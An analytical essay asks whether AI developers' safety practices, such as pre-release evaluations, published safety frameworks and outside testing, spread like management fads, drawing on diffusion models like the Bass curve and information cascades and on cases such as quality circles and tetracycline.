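# Do AI safety practices spread like management fads?

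## What is a management fad, and which AI safety practices might be one?

A management fad is a practice that many firms adopt by copying one another, with little evidence that it works, and that most of them later drop. Business scholars usually apply the term to office and factory techniques such as total quality management or business process re-engineering. Since about 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted practices meant to keep those models from causing serious harm. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish the rules they intend to follow, let some outsiders check their work, and report some of what goes wrong. Although no law required these practices for most of that time, they are similar from one company to the next. The companies may have reached the same conclusions from the same evidence, copied one another, or followed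 a government's lead.

### Four explanations of adoption

Research on the spread of innovations long assumed that any innovation that spreads is worth adopting. In *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, the management scholar Eric Abrahamson (1991) objected that this assumption makes it very hard to ask when inefficient practices spread and when firms reject efficient ones. He described three other explanations of adoption alongside the usual one.

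The usual explanation for why a practice spreads is efficient choice, in which managers know their goals and what a practice will do for them, and pick whatever serves best. The conditions are demanding. Fichman, in *IT Innovation Research*, quotes Abrahamson as saying that decision-makers have "little uncertainty" about their goals or about how efficient the innovation is. An AI developer would meet these conditions if it tested whether its models would help with weapons because such tests had a known record of preventing harm.

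Under forced selection, a powerful organisation outside the industry decides which practices firms adopt. Alharbi and Mamman (2015), in *Why Human Resource Management Innovations have many Versions*, point out that coercion can push firms into a useless practice or away from a useful one. In AI safety, the obvious example of such an organisation is a legislature. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier (the most capable) models to write, publish and comply with a safety policy. The text appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

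Managers follow both fads and fashions when they cannot tell what a practice will do or what they should be aiming at. In a fad they copy one another, while in a fashion they copy authorities outside the industry, such as consultancies and business schools, which can persuade but cannot compel them. People tend to use the two words interchangeably, but the difference matters for AI because the field has an outside authority of roughly this kind in METR, which traces the idea of a published safety policy to its own work in 2023. A developer that wrote such a policy on METR's advice followed a fashion, whereas one that wrote it because its rivals had done so joined a fad.

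Copying peers need not be foolish. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999) describes three pressures to adopt a practice that grow with the number of adopters. A firm without the practice may begin to look illegitimate to the people whose support it needs. It may fear being left behind if the practice succeeds. Or its managers may suppose that so many adopters must know something. None of these pressures requires any news about results, so they push firms towards imitation, which means adopting a practice because others have, whatever they got out of it. A firm that waits to see how earlier adopters fared, and follows them because they did well, is engaged in social learning, which Rosenkopf and Abrahamson treat as efficient choice under incomplete information.

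Quality circles, small groups of workers who meet to discuss how to improve the quality of what they make, rose and fell as a fad within a decade. In surveys collected in *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996), nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting circles between 1980 and 1982. One estimate for the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, was 90%. Articles about circles multiplied until 1983 but were back at their old level by 1986. A later survey found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted circles in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987. *Quality Circles After the Fad* (Lawler and Mohrman, 1985) described distinct advantages of the technique, along with design faults that often led circles to self-destruct.

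### The developers and their practices

Few companies train frontier models because it costs so much. By METR's count, twelve developers had published a policy on severe risks by December 2025. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Sixteen companies had promised such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more did so later.

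Conditions in a group like this are close to ideal for imitation. Theories of bandwagons assume that members hear about each other's adoptions, and AI developers can hardly avoid hearing, because the companies post their policies on their websites and governments, journalists and nonprofits compare them. The group's small size also makes its history hard to analyse. One more adopter among twelve developers raises the share of adopters by about eight percentage points, compared with a fifth of a point among the Fortune 500. That leaves little data for fitting statistical models of diffusion, including the best-known one, the Bass model.

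Five AI safety practices might be fads. The most basic is pre-deployment evaluation, testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before releasing it. For example, Anthropic tested how much access to its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons, and how well the model could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards different model abilities require. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold in biology, which a model crosses if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits to not releasing a model that has crossed this threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Nine of the twelve policies METR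 compared contain thresholds of some kind.

Developers often publish a system card when they release a new model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. In the card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, OpenAI disclosed that versions without safeguards were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with known biological threats.

Outside testing means that people independent of the developer examine the model. In an early case in 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR later split from, test GPT-4 before its release. Incident disclosure means telling the public or a government that a model caused harm or behaved dangerously. For example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to break into other organisations' systems.

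These practices depend on one another. A capability threshold is useless unless somebody measures the capability, so a developer that copies a rival's framework has more or less committed itself to evaluations too. Counting adopted practices can therefore overstate how many separate decisions developers made.

### Four tests

The number of adopters alone fits all of Abrahamson's explanations equally well, so telling them apart requires other facts, starting with dates. A developer adopts a practice when it publicly takes it up, and the adoption date is the date of its first published document or action. Adoptions should follow rivals' adoptions if developers copy one another, and should follow findings if developers respond to evidence. But outside events such as a summit deadline, a new law or an alarming result can lead many firms to adopt a practice in the same month, which looks just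 like imitation on a chart.

Even a clear sequence of leader and followers doesn't show what kind of copying took place. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild, 1996), a study of how companies choose investment bankers, distinguishes between copying what is common, copying firms with certain features, and copying what seems to have worked for others. Only the last is social learning, but all three put followers after a leader. The motive may also change as a practice spreads. *Patterns in the Diffusion of Strategies Across Organizations* (O'Neill, Pouder and Buchholtz, 1998) takes up an older argument by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell that early adopters commonly want better performance, but past a certain point adoption brings legitimacy instead. So the first company to write an AI safety framework may have had different reasons from the twelfth.

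Another test is whether firms adopt a practice in name but not in substance, a gap called decoupling. This was a serious problem with total quality management, a programme for improving quality across a whole company. Alharbi and Mamman cite a complaint from the 1990s that companies adopted bits and pieces of the programme and then reported that they were running it. Firms have a motive to do this, because being associated with a practice may improve their reputation whether or not they use it well. A study of 109 companies, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, found that the more often the press mentioned a company alongside a rising technology fashion, the better its reputation score in the following year's ranking.

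All twelve AI policies cover accountability and how the policy will be updated, according to METR. Only seven commit to testing that brings out a model's full abilities, which is costly and without which a capability threshold means little. This pattern is suspicious but inconclusive, because the counts cover only what companies promise, and companies may do less or more than that. A company that departs from the original policies also hasn't necessarily adopted the practice in name only. NVIDIA and Cohere put more weight on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophe, and that may suit what they sell. Alharbi and Mamman argue that firms do better to adapt a borrowed practice than to impose it whole, and that so many borrowed practices disappoint partly because firms fail to adapt them. The main question is whether companies kept the parts that make the practice effective when they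 copied it.

Another question is whether companies adopt practices in response to evidence. Two kinds of evidence are easily confused. Some evidence shows that models are dangerous, such as OpenAI's finding that o1-preview could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats. Other evidence would show that a practice reduces the danger, for instance that outside testers catch problems in-house testers miss, or that developers with thresholds release fewer harmful models than those without. Evidence of danger gives a company reason to act, but it does not favour one remedy over another. American manufacturers were in much the same position in the early 1980s, when Japanese competition gave them a strong incentive to improve quality but no particular reason to think that quality circles would achieve this.

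The distinction is hard to draw for evaluations, because their purpose is to produce evidence of danger. An evaluation that finds a dangerous ability has succeeded as a measurement, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on what the developer does next.

Lack of proof that a safety practice works is not enough to call it a fad, because most of these practices aim to prevent rare disasters, and nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen. But scholars expect copying in just such cases. Bendor, Huberman and Wu (2018), in *Management Fads, Pedagogies, and other Soft Technologies*, model fads as practices without clear objective evidence of merit, which people judge partly for themselves and partly by what their peers have chosen. How firms respond when evidence does arrive is a more telling sign. In Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's simulations, bandwagons formed even when potential adopters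 learned that the practice had lost others money. The way people talk about a practice may also be a clue. Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in *Management Fashion*, found that talk was enthusiastic and unreasoned while a fashion was rising and became measured only as it declined.

The remaining test is whether firms drop the practice together. This is the most recognisable mark of a fad, but it too can have innocent causes. Abrahamson notes that a technique may rise and fall because a regulator imposed it and then withdrew the rule, or because it solved a problem that later went away. Developers that stopped testing for a danger after removing it would be acting sensibly. Retreats can also be hard to see, since firms seldom abandon an old practice completely and may keep using its name for whatever replaced it. AI safety practices are also young. Quality circles collapsed five to seven years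 after many American firms adopted them. The first safety framework dates from September 2023, so one still in force in December 2026 has lasted at most a little over three years, which is weak evidence that it will endure.

A practice that does badly on the test of timing, because it spread almost entirely by imitation, could still be a good one. Phillips Carson, Lanier and colleagues (1999), in *A historical perspective on fad adoption and abandonment*, allow that a fad can stop being one once it has shown its worth in enough different settings. The same practice may also work at one firm and fail at another. O'Neill and colleagues found this plausible for mergers and downsizing, where late adopters overlook how their own situation differs from that of the pioneers. Some practices even become more useful as more firms copy them, as communication standards do. This may be slightly true of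 safety frameworks, since a government or an outside tester can compare developers more easily if they all measure the same abilities. But imitation makes a practice's popularity a poor guide to its merit. If twelve companies use a practice but eleven of them copied the twelfth, their agreement reflects one company's judgement, rather than the strong evidence that twelve independent assessments would provide.

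## How do models of imitation describe the spread of a practice?

Some firms look into a practice for themselves, others wait to see who moves first, and most probably do a bit of both. Researchers in marketing, economics and sociology have modeled how a practice spreads through such decisions. The models differ mainly in what a firm can see of the others. It may see only how many have adopted the practice, or also the order in which they adopted it or how well they have done since. These differences greatly affect what happens to a practice once it disappoints.

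### The Bass model

The best-known model comes from marketing, where Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) set out to predict when people would first buy a new kind of household good. Bass assumed that the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. The model gave good predictions of the size and timing of peak sales when applied to past sales of eleven consumer durables. A later review, *Diffusion of New Products*, reports that the pattern has recurred across many products, services and countries.

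The same mathematics works for firms and practices. Let F(t) be the share of firms that have adopted by time t, so that 1 − F(t) is the share that have not. The central quantity is the adoption hazard, which is the share of the remaining firms that adopt in a given period. Bass made it rise in a straight line with the share of adopters:

adoption hazard = p + qF(t)

The rate p covers adoption for reasons unrelated to peers, and q measures how strongly existing adopters influence the rest to adopt. At the start nobody has adopted, so F is zero and the hazard is p. Near the end, the few firms that have not adopted face a hazard of almost p + q.

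To find how fast adoption grows across the whole industry, multiply the hazard by the share of firms still available to adopt:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

As F rises, the first bracket grows because more adopters can influence the rest, and the second shrinks because fewer firms are left to influence. If q is larger than p, the first effect dominates early on and adoption speeds up. Later the second effect dominates and adoption slows, so the graph of F against time is S-shaped.

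An exact formula for the curve takes two more steps. Dividing both sides by the two brackets and integrating from a start with no adopters gives

(p + qF) / (1 − F) = p·e^((p+q)t)

and solving this for F gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

The moment of fastest adoption follows from the growth equation. Multiplied out, its right-hand side is p + (q − p)F − qF², a parabola whose top lies at F = (q − p)/2q. This is always below one half, and comes close to it only when q is much larger than p. At that value of F, the left-hand side of the integrated equation works out to exactly q, so p·e^((p+q)t) = q, and the time of the peak is

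t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38 per year, new adoptions peak at about 6.2 years, which is the natural logarithm of q/p (2.54) divided by p + q (0.41). By then 46% of firms have adopted, and about 11% of the industry is adopting each year, up from 3% at the start.

If q is zero, firms ignore one another, and the formula reduces to F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.03t). The curve is no longer S-shaped. Adoption is fastest on the first day and then slows, because a constant 3% of the remaining firms adopt each year. Half the industry has adopted after about 23 years, compared with six and a half years with imitation.

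| Years since the start | Share adopted, q = 0.38 | Share adopted, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 15% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 14% |
| 10 | 81% | 26% |
| 15 | 97% | 36% |

The two curves are almost indistinguishable for the first year. If p were zero, nobody would ever adopt the practice, because there would be no earlier adopters to imitate. But over the whole run in the first example, p directly accounts for only about a fifth of adoptions, and q accounts for the rest.

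Neither p nor q identifies why firms adopt a practice. Firms that tested the practice themselves, obeyed a law or listened to a consultant would all count towards p, so a high p is not necessarily a sign of good judgement. The rate q covers social learning as well as imitation, so a high q does not necessarily indicate herd behaviour. Processes without any peer influence can also produce an S-curve.

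Bass's assumptions suit household goods better than management practices. The model fixes the population of potential adopters, so no firms enter or leave the industry. It gives all adopters equal influence, so the market leader's decision counts for no more than an obscure rival's. It also assumes that nobody abandons what they have adopted, so F can only rise. That last assumption did no harm to Bass, who was counting first purchases, but abandonment is the most important part of a fad. The Bass curve can describe the spread of quality circles across American companies in the early 1980s, but it can't describe their collapse.

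The smooth curve also depends on a large population. With the same p and q in a group of twelve, about the number of frontier AI developers, the first adoption would raise the hazard for everyone else from 0.03 to about 0.06. Whether it came in year one or year four would depend largely on luck, and the rest of the curve would shift with it.

### Information cascades

Bass's equation doesn't explain why one firm's adoption should influence another's. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, proposed that each firm treats the choices of earlier firms as evidence about the practice. This is rational and requires no social pressure or taste for conformity, but it can lead to an informational cascade, in which each firm follows the earlier ones and ignores its own information.

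In the simplest models of imitation, firms decide one at a time whether to adopt a practice, which is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. Each firm investigates privately and receives a favourable or unfavourable signal, which is right, say, 60% of the time. It can see what earlier firms chose but not the signals behind their choices. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the firm tosses a coin.

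Suppose the practice is worthwhile. The first firm has only its own signal, so it adopts with probability 0.6. The second firm can infer the first firm's signal from its choice. If the second firm's own signal agrees, it makes the same choice; if not, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin. Both firms adopt with probability 0.48, which is 0.36 for two favourable signals plus 0.12 for a favourable signal, then an unfavourable one and a toss that comes up "adopt". By the same reasoning, both reject with probability 0.28. They split with probability 0.24, in which case the third firm learns nothing from their choices and the process in effect begins again.

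After two adoptions, the third firm will adopt even if its own signal is unfavourable. The first firm's signal must have been favourable and the second firm's probably was. Together these narrowly outweigh one unfavourable signal, so the third firm would still put the chance that the practice is worthwhile at 53%. Because it would adopt either way, later firms cannot infer its signal from its choice. The fourth firm and every firm after it are therefore in the same position as the third. Two early rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way.

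A split restarts the process, so the share of cascades that end in the wrong choice is 0.28 out of 0.76, or about 37%. The share is the same when the practice is worthless, but in that case the mistake is that everyone adopts it. Cascades also form quickly, and the probability that ten firms decide without starting one is below 0.1%.

Firms in a cascade go wrong more often than they would if they pooled their signals. If twelve firms pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 25% of the time, and a hundred firms would be wrong about 2% of the time. In a cascade, the figure stays at 37% however many firms there are. An outsider who saw a thousand firms adopt a practice should be only 63% confident in it, the same as if they had seen two firms adopt it, and barely more than a single firm's signal would justify. More accurate signals reduce the error, but even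 at 75% accuracy, about 19% of cascades settle on the wrong choice.

A better-informed pioneer can make wrong cascades more common. Suppose the first firm's signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, and every firm knows this. The second firm then copies the first even when their signals differ, and everyone else follows, so the whole industry is wrong whenever the pioneer is, which is 39% of the time. If the pioneer's accuracy were 59%, the second firm would act on its own signal, later firms could learn from both, and the share of wrong cascades would drop to about 34%. Bikhchandani and colleagues concluded that anyone studying a change in mass behaviour should look closely at the early leaders. They suggested that the best-informed are also likely to go first, because they gain least from waiting to learn from others.

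A cascade rests on so little information that a little more can break it. Suppose many firms have adopted the practice when someone publishes a report against it, and that such reports are right only 55% of the time, which makes the report weaker evidence than any single firm's private signal. A firm with an unfavourable signal would now put the chance that the practice is worth adopting at 48% instead of 53%, and would reject it. A firm with a favourable signal would still adopt. Later firms can therefore infer a firm's signal from its choice again, and if the next two firms both reject, a cascade of rejection starts. The number of firms that had already adopted makes no difference.

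A steady trickle of public evidence therefore makes a correct cascade considerably more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance that people choosing in turn would be in the correct cascade by the thousandth person, if each private signal was right 75% of the time. The chance was 81% without public evidence, 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and 98% with ten. But weak evidence released before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because the first choices then reveal less about what the choosers privately knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the popularity of oat bran in America, which rose suddenly after early medical reports that it lowered cholesterol and collapsed when a new study contradicted those reports. A later study found oat bran moderately effective.

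This fragility separates cascades from other kinds of conformity. When firms adopt a practice to avoid looking illegitimate, or because it is useful to do as others do, each new adopter makes it harder for the rest to refuse the practice or drop it. Later adopters in a cascade add no such pressure. If most firms drop a practice after one mildly bad report, a cascade was probably sustaining it, whereas a practice that survives several damning reports is sustained by something else.

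Real cases are harder to classify. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a village in New Mexico where hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. Among 84 growers, the share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, when the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The economists suggest this may have been an incorrect cascade that corrected itself. But the villagers gave up the corn after eating it, so learning from experience explains the episode at least as well.

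In the basic model, the villagers could not have changed their minds, because each actor decides only once. When a cascade breaks, only later firms act differently. The model also covers the extreme case in which firms observe only one another's actions. If they could also see one another's private signals, a long enough run of contrary signals would change the whole industry's behavior. Pure cascades should therefore be less likely among firms that publish their reasoning, as AI developers do to some extent.

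### Copying success stories

*In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) uses a computer simulation to show that fads can arise even when firms watch how adopters fare. The simulation models what the paper calls adaptive emulation, in which firms that believe they are failing imitate their most successful peers. If the borrowed practice disappoints, the firm drops it and looks for another, while firms that are doing well have no reason to look. The simulation produced realistic waves of adoption even when the innovations were entirely worthless.

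A much cruder example shows how this can happen. Ten of 100 firms use a worthless practice, and every firm's results are pure luck. Each year, the worse-performing half of the firms copy whatever the top performer does. The top performer has a 10% chance of being a user. If it is, about 45 of the 90 non-users adopt the practice, raising the number of users from 10 to about 55. If it is not, about five of the ten users drop the practice. Once there are 55 users, the next year's top performer has a 45% chance of being a non-user, in which case about half of the users drop the practice.

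Because the practice has no effect, these gains and losses cancel out on average. In any one industry, however, use rises and falls sharply because all the disappointed firms copy the same star. The chance that the star uses the practice equals the share of firms using it. Popularity therefore raises the adoption hazard, as it does through q in the Bass model, even though no firm in the example cares how popular the practice is.

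Strang and Macy varied their assumptions about how managers make decisions, and found that faddish cycles were most robust for innovations with modest benefits. A small benefit probably makes users overrepresented among success stories, which starts a wave of adoption, but it doesn't protect most of them from a bad year, which ends the wave. If so, mass abandonment is weak evidence that a practice was useless. An industry might well adopt a mildly helpful practice, abandon it after disappointing results, and replace it with something no better.

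The firms in this simulation can see which firms actually perform best. Real managers hear about other firms through the business press, conferences and consultants, which give successes far more attention than failures. *Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias in the Transmission of Cultural Traits* presents a model in which firms choose one after another and can observe earlier adopters' payoffs, but large successes are more conspicuous and observers don't correct for this. Suppose one adopter in five succeeds, and onlookers hear about every success but only a quarter of the failures. Out of 100 adopters, they hear of 20 successes and 20 failures, so the practice appears to succeed half the time.

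The experiments in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* found that true but selected examples could strongly alter what people believed and decided. Telling people that a story is true does not help, because the problem is which stories they hear. The paper's example of a collection of success stories is Peters and Waterman's 1982 bestseller, *In Search of Excellence*.

In *In search of the Élite*, Strang and Still (2004) compared the simulation with the accounts of managers on benchmarking teams, which study how other companies do things. As in the simulation, the managers described a search that began with a problem, concentrated on performance and relied heavily on success stories. But they also paid close attention to prestigious firms, whether or not those were the top performers, and Strang and Still revised the model accordingly. Prestige may well play a larger role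 than the managers said in interviews, because people who have copied a famous company have some reason to say they were after results.

Other simulations vary whom the firms copy. Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, in *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, added consultants who sell techniques to the firms. Both groups copy whichever of their peers are performing best. The consultants are no cleverer than their clients, although people often picture consultants as masters of rhetoric who engineer each new fashion. Firms may instead copy whatever is most common. Posen et al. (2020), in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*, identified conditions under which this tends to spread bad practices.

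The line between imitation and social learning is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest. Every firm in Strang and Macy's simulation is a social learner, yet the industry still has fads. Even if managers looked at results before adopting a practice, evidence may not have driven its spread. The results must also have been sufficient to distinguish a good practice from a bad one, which usually requires a fair number of cases, some account of the failures and a comparison with firms that did not adopt the practice.

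### Governments, peers and professions

The models so far include only firms that are free to choose, with no government or professional bodies. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell tried to explain why organisations in the same field become so alike. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause. Their theory, which has no equations, describes three pressures, any of which can make organisations more similar without making them more efficient.

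Coercive pressure comes from bodies on which an organisation depends, above all the state. It includes informal demands as well as laws, so a firm may face it long before a statute takes effect. Mimetic pressure arises from uncertainty, when a firm that cannot tell what works copies another that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who trained the same way, read the same journals and move between the same employers bring a shared idea of how to do the job properly.

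The first two correspond roughly to Abrahamson's forced selection and fads. Normative pressure resembles what he calls fashion, but it often comes from inside the company. A consultancy has to persuade a company from outside, whereas a new head of department may bring the norm from their profession and consider it negligent to go without the practice.

In a lecture forty years later, also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) stated the theory's conditions more clearly. Fierce competition that quickly drives out poor performers is enough to make firms in the same niche alike. Without such competition, firms may still become alike if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one further condition holds: they are subject to common regulation, success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or professional projects or certification are present. These conditions can all hold at once,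 so similarity between firms is poor evidence for any one pressure.

O'Neill and colleagues describe work by the management scholar Christine Oliver, who argued that organisations sometimes avoid or defy such pressures. Those that depend on powerful stakeholders resist changes that would hurt those stakeholders, and quickly adopt what powerful customers suggest. A practice may therefore stop spreading well before every firm has adopted it, even when the remaining firms are under the same public pressure as the adopters. In the Bass model, by contrast, every firm eventually adopts.

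The most useful idea about what happens when a practice fails comes from two other sociologists, Meyer and Rowan, in 1977. They argued that many formal structures exist because society expects them, and that organisations gain legitimacy and resources by having them. In their view, an organisation has nothing to gain from looking closely at whether such a structure works, and could be embarrassed by the result. Organisations therefore separate the structure from their daily activities, which is known as decoupling, and replace inspection and evaluation with "a logic of confidence and good faith". On this account, a firm that adopted a practice for legitimacy will keep it on paper even if the results are bad, and carry on much as before.

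The theory explains much less about how practices disappear, which is a problem for the study of fads. Powell conceded in the lecture that an old practice may have to go before a new one can take hold, and that the theory needs an equivalent account of how organisations abandon practices. A reasonable guess is that a practice adopted under coercion is at risk when the authority loses interest, and that one spread by mimicry is at risk when the most admired firms give it up.

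### What each model predicts

The table below gives the models' predictions about timing, failure and abandonment. The abandonment entries for the three pressures are inferences that go beyond what DiMaggio and Powell proposed.

| Model | Timing of adoption | Response to failure | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bass model | An S-curve that is steepest before half the firms have adopted, provided q exceeds p | None, because p and q stay the same whatever the results | Impossible |
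| Information cascade | A few independent choices, then a long run of identical ones | Firms do not see results, but weak public evidence can break the run | Later firms stop adopting; earlier adopters do not get to reconsider |
| Strang and Macy's simulation | Bursts of adoption after a user becomes a conspicuous success | Disappointed firms drop the practice and copy the current star | Frequent and in waves, even for mildly useful practices |
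| Coercive pressure | Clusters around laws, deadlines and official demands, whatever peers have done | Firms comply on paper and may change little else | Likely once the authority withdraws the demand |
| Mimetic pressure | Follows prominent peers, and faster when success is hard to judge | Firms keep the practice for as long as respected peers do | Likely to spread from prominent firms to the rest |
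| Normative pressure | Follows the movement of trained staff and the spread of professional standards | Depends on whether the profession changes its mind | Slow, as new standards replace old ones |

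## How have researchers told imitation from other causes in earlier cases?

Adoption can follow an S-shaped curve even when firms pay no attention to one another. The Bass model also predicts this curve when q exceeds p, and researchers have often read it as a sign that adopters influenced one another. To tell imitation from other causes, researchers have had to use other evidence, and some famous cases of imitation have turned out to have other, or at least more complicated, explanations.

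### Why an S-curve proves little

Suppose a danger grows by the same amount every year, and each firm adopts a safeguard once the danger passes the level it will tolerate. These limits follow a bell curve, with most firms near the average and a few very cautious or very relaxed. The cautious firms adopt early, most firms follow within a few years of one another, and the relaxed firms adopt gradually at the end. The table compares this process with the Bass curve for p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. In this example, the danger reaches firms' limits after an average of 6.6 years, with a standard deviation of 3.6 years.

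| Years since the start | Share adopted, Bass model | Share adopted, firms ignoring one another |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 10% |
| 4 | 23% | 24% |
| 6 | 44% | 43% |
| 8 | 65% | 65% |
| 10 | 81% | 83% |
| 12 | 91% | 93% |

The two curves always differ by less than four percentage points, which is too little for anyone to tell them apart by eye in an industry of twelve firms.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, describe a commercial version of the same process, in which a product's price falls steadily and buyers differ in what they will pay. Learning can also give the curve this shape. Most firms wait while there are few results, many adopt once results have built up, and then only those hardest to convince remain.

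A common shock usually produces a different pattern of adoption from imitation. Van den Bulte and Lilien repeat the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, because they are reacting to the rain and not to one another. A deadline likewise produces a sudden jump in adoption. But many outside pressures, such as press attention or a regulator's interest, build up over months or years and can produce a smooth rise.

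Gradual pressures also make the obvious statistical test unreliable. That test is checking whether firms become more likely to adopt as the share of adopters grows. Anything else that grows over the same period will be correlated with that share, and a researcher who leaves it out of the model will attribute its effect to peers.

In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2009), the economist H. Peyton Young found a way to learn more from the adoption curve. Young compared social learning with contagion, in which contact with adopters is enough to spread a practice, and social influence, in which each actor waits until enough others have adopted. Young looked for features of each curve that hold however much the actors differ.

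Contagion can be tested using the adoption hazard divided by the share of adopters, F. In the Bass model this ratio is p/F + q, which can only fall as F rises. It still falls if every firm has its own p and q, because the most responsive firms tend to adopt early, which lowers the average among those left. So if the ratio rises at any point, simple contagion cannot explain the curve unless the rates themselves changed. The other two processes can make the ratio rise. For instance, if the results of early adopters satisfy the typical firm, a large part of the industry may adopt almost at once.

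This test can separate the two nearly identical curves in the table. In the Bass model, the ratio falls steadily from 0.73 in year 2 to 0.41 in year 12. Among the firms that ignore one another, it falls to 0.44 around the middle and then rises to 0.58. But that rise depends on the last few adopters. By year 12 only about one firm in twelve has yet to adopt, so in a small industry the result would depend on a single company's decision. A rising ratio also doesn't show what caused adoption instead of contagion. In this example, the cause was a growing danger that every firm could see for itself, not social influence or social learning.

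### Doctors and a new antibiotic

The best-known dispute over a case of contagion concerns tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in the United States in November 1953. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), Coleman, Katz and Menzel traced its adoption by 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities. Interviewers asked doctors whom they discussed medicine with and went to for advice, and prescription records showed when each doctor began using the drug. The study became a standard example of an innovation that spread from colleague to colleague.

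Van den Bulte and Lilien doubted that tetracycline had spread by imitation even before they ran any statistics, because doctors had little reason to consult one another about it. The drug belonged to a familiar family, had fewer side effects than its rivals and cost patients the same. Doctors could soon see whether it had worked. Lederle, which launched the drug, had also budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the country in the first year, about two a week, plus journal advertisements and visits from salesmen. The original study began as a project for the drug company Pfizer, which wanted to know whether its own advertising was worthwhile, yet the published analysis left advertising out.

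Doctors' reports of their sources only partly fit this account. When asked what had first influenced them, 57% named salesmen and 7% named colleagues. But 20% said colleagues had influenced them most, and 28% named colleagues as their last source of information before adopting the drug, more than named any other source. Salesmen made doctors aware of the drug, and some doctors then seem to have wanted a second opinion.

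For the statistical test, Van den Bulte and Lilien followed 121 of the doctors over 17 months, during which 105 adopted the drug. They estimated how the chance that a doctor who had not yet adopted would do so in a given month depended on personal characteristics and on how many of the doctor's contacts already used the drug. They measured exposure to colleagues in four ways, and contagion was statistically significant with each. The odds of adoption were two to three times as high for a doctor with maximum exposure as for a doctor with none.

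They then added the number of pages of tetracycline advertising in three widely read medical magazines, assuming that a quarter of the effect wore off each month. The contagion effect became insignificant in all four versions, and the estimate turned negative in two of them. Lederle's advertising had a large effect, and a model with advertising but no contagion fitted the data about as well as a model with both.

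This does not quite rule out contagion among the doctors. Lederle's accumulated advertising and the share of adopters rose almost together, so some of the effect of contagion could have been counted as an effect of advertising, the reverse of the error possible in the older studies. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that a strong marketing effect might hide a weaker social one in a model that treats hearing about a drug and deciding to use it as a single step. Their better evidence comes from comparing doctors within the same month, when all faced the same advertising. Those with more adopters among their contacts were not significantly more likely to adopt.

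Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, had already concluded that contagion was not the main force behind the drug's spread, even without taking advertising into account. A more recent reanalysis, which grouped the doctors by city and month, found the marketing result misleading and concluded that networks did contribute. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of physicians in Manhattan, found that contagion persisted after controlling for time, individual salespeople, other marketing and local conditions. The effect was modest, with a marketing "social multiplier" of about 11%.

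The tetracycline case mostly shows the value of looking for other causes before refining a model of imitation. Van den Bulte and Lilien first asked who was promoting the drug and how much doubt doctors would have felt about adopting it. Those questions led them to Lederle's marketing, a variable that decades of increasingly refined network models had left out. For AI safety practices, the counterpart of Lederle would be any organisation that was urging all the developers to do the same thing at the same time.

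### Friends who were alike already

Even with a perfect record of outside pressures, researchers could mistake similarity for imitation, because connected actors tend to be similar and similar actors tend to do similar things. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates this with the question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" A child might jump because the friend's example was inspiring, because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills and each would have jumped anyway, or because the bridge is collapsing.

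Shalizi and Thomas proved that observation alone generally cannot separate influence from similarity if the trait that makes actors alike is hidden. Suppose two firms have close ties because both have unusually cautious leaders, and nobody can measure caution. One firm's adoption of a safeguard is evidence that its leaders are cautious and, because of the tie, that the other firm's leaders are too. Cautious leaders are likely to adopt safeguards, so the first firm's adoption predicts the second's, even if the second never noticed it. Knowing which firm adopted first does not help, because one could adopt before the other without influencing it.

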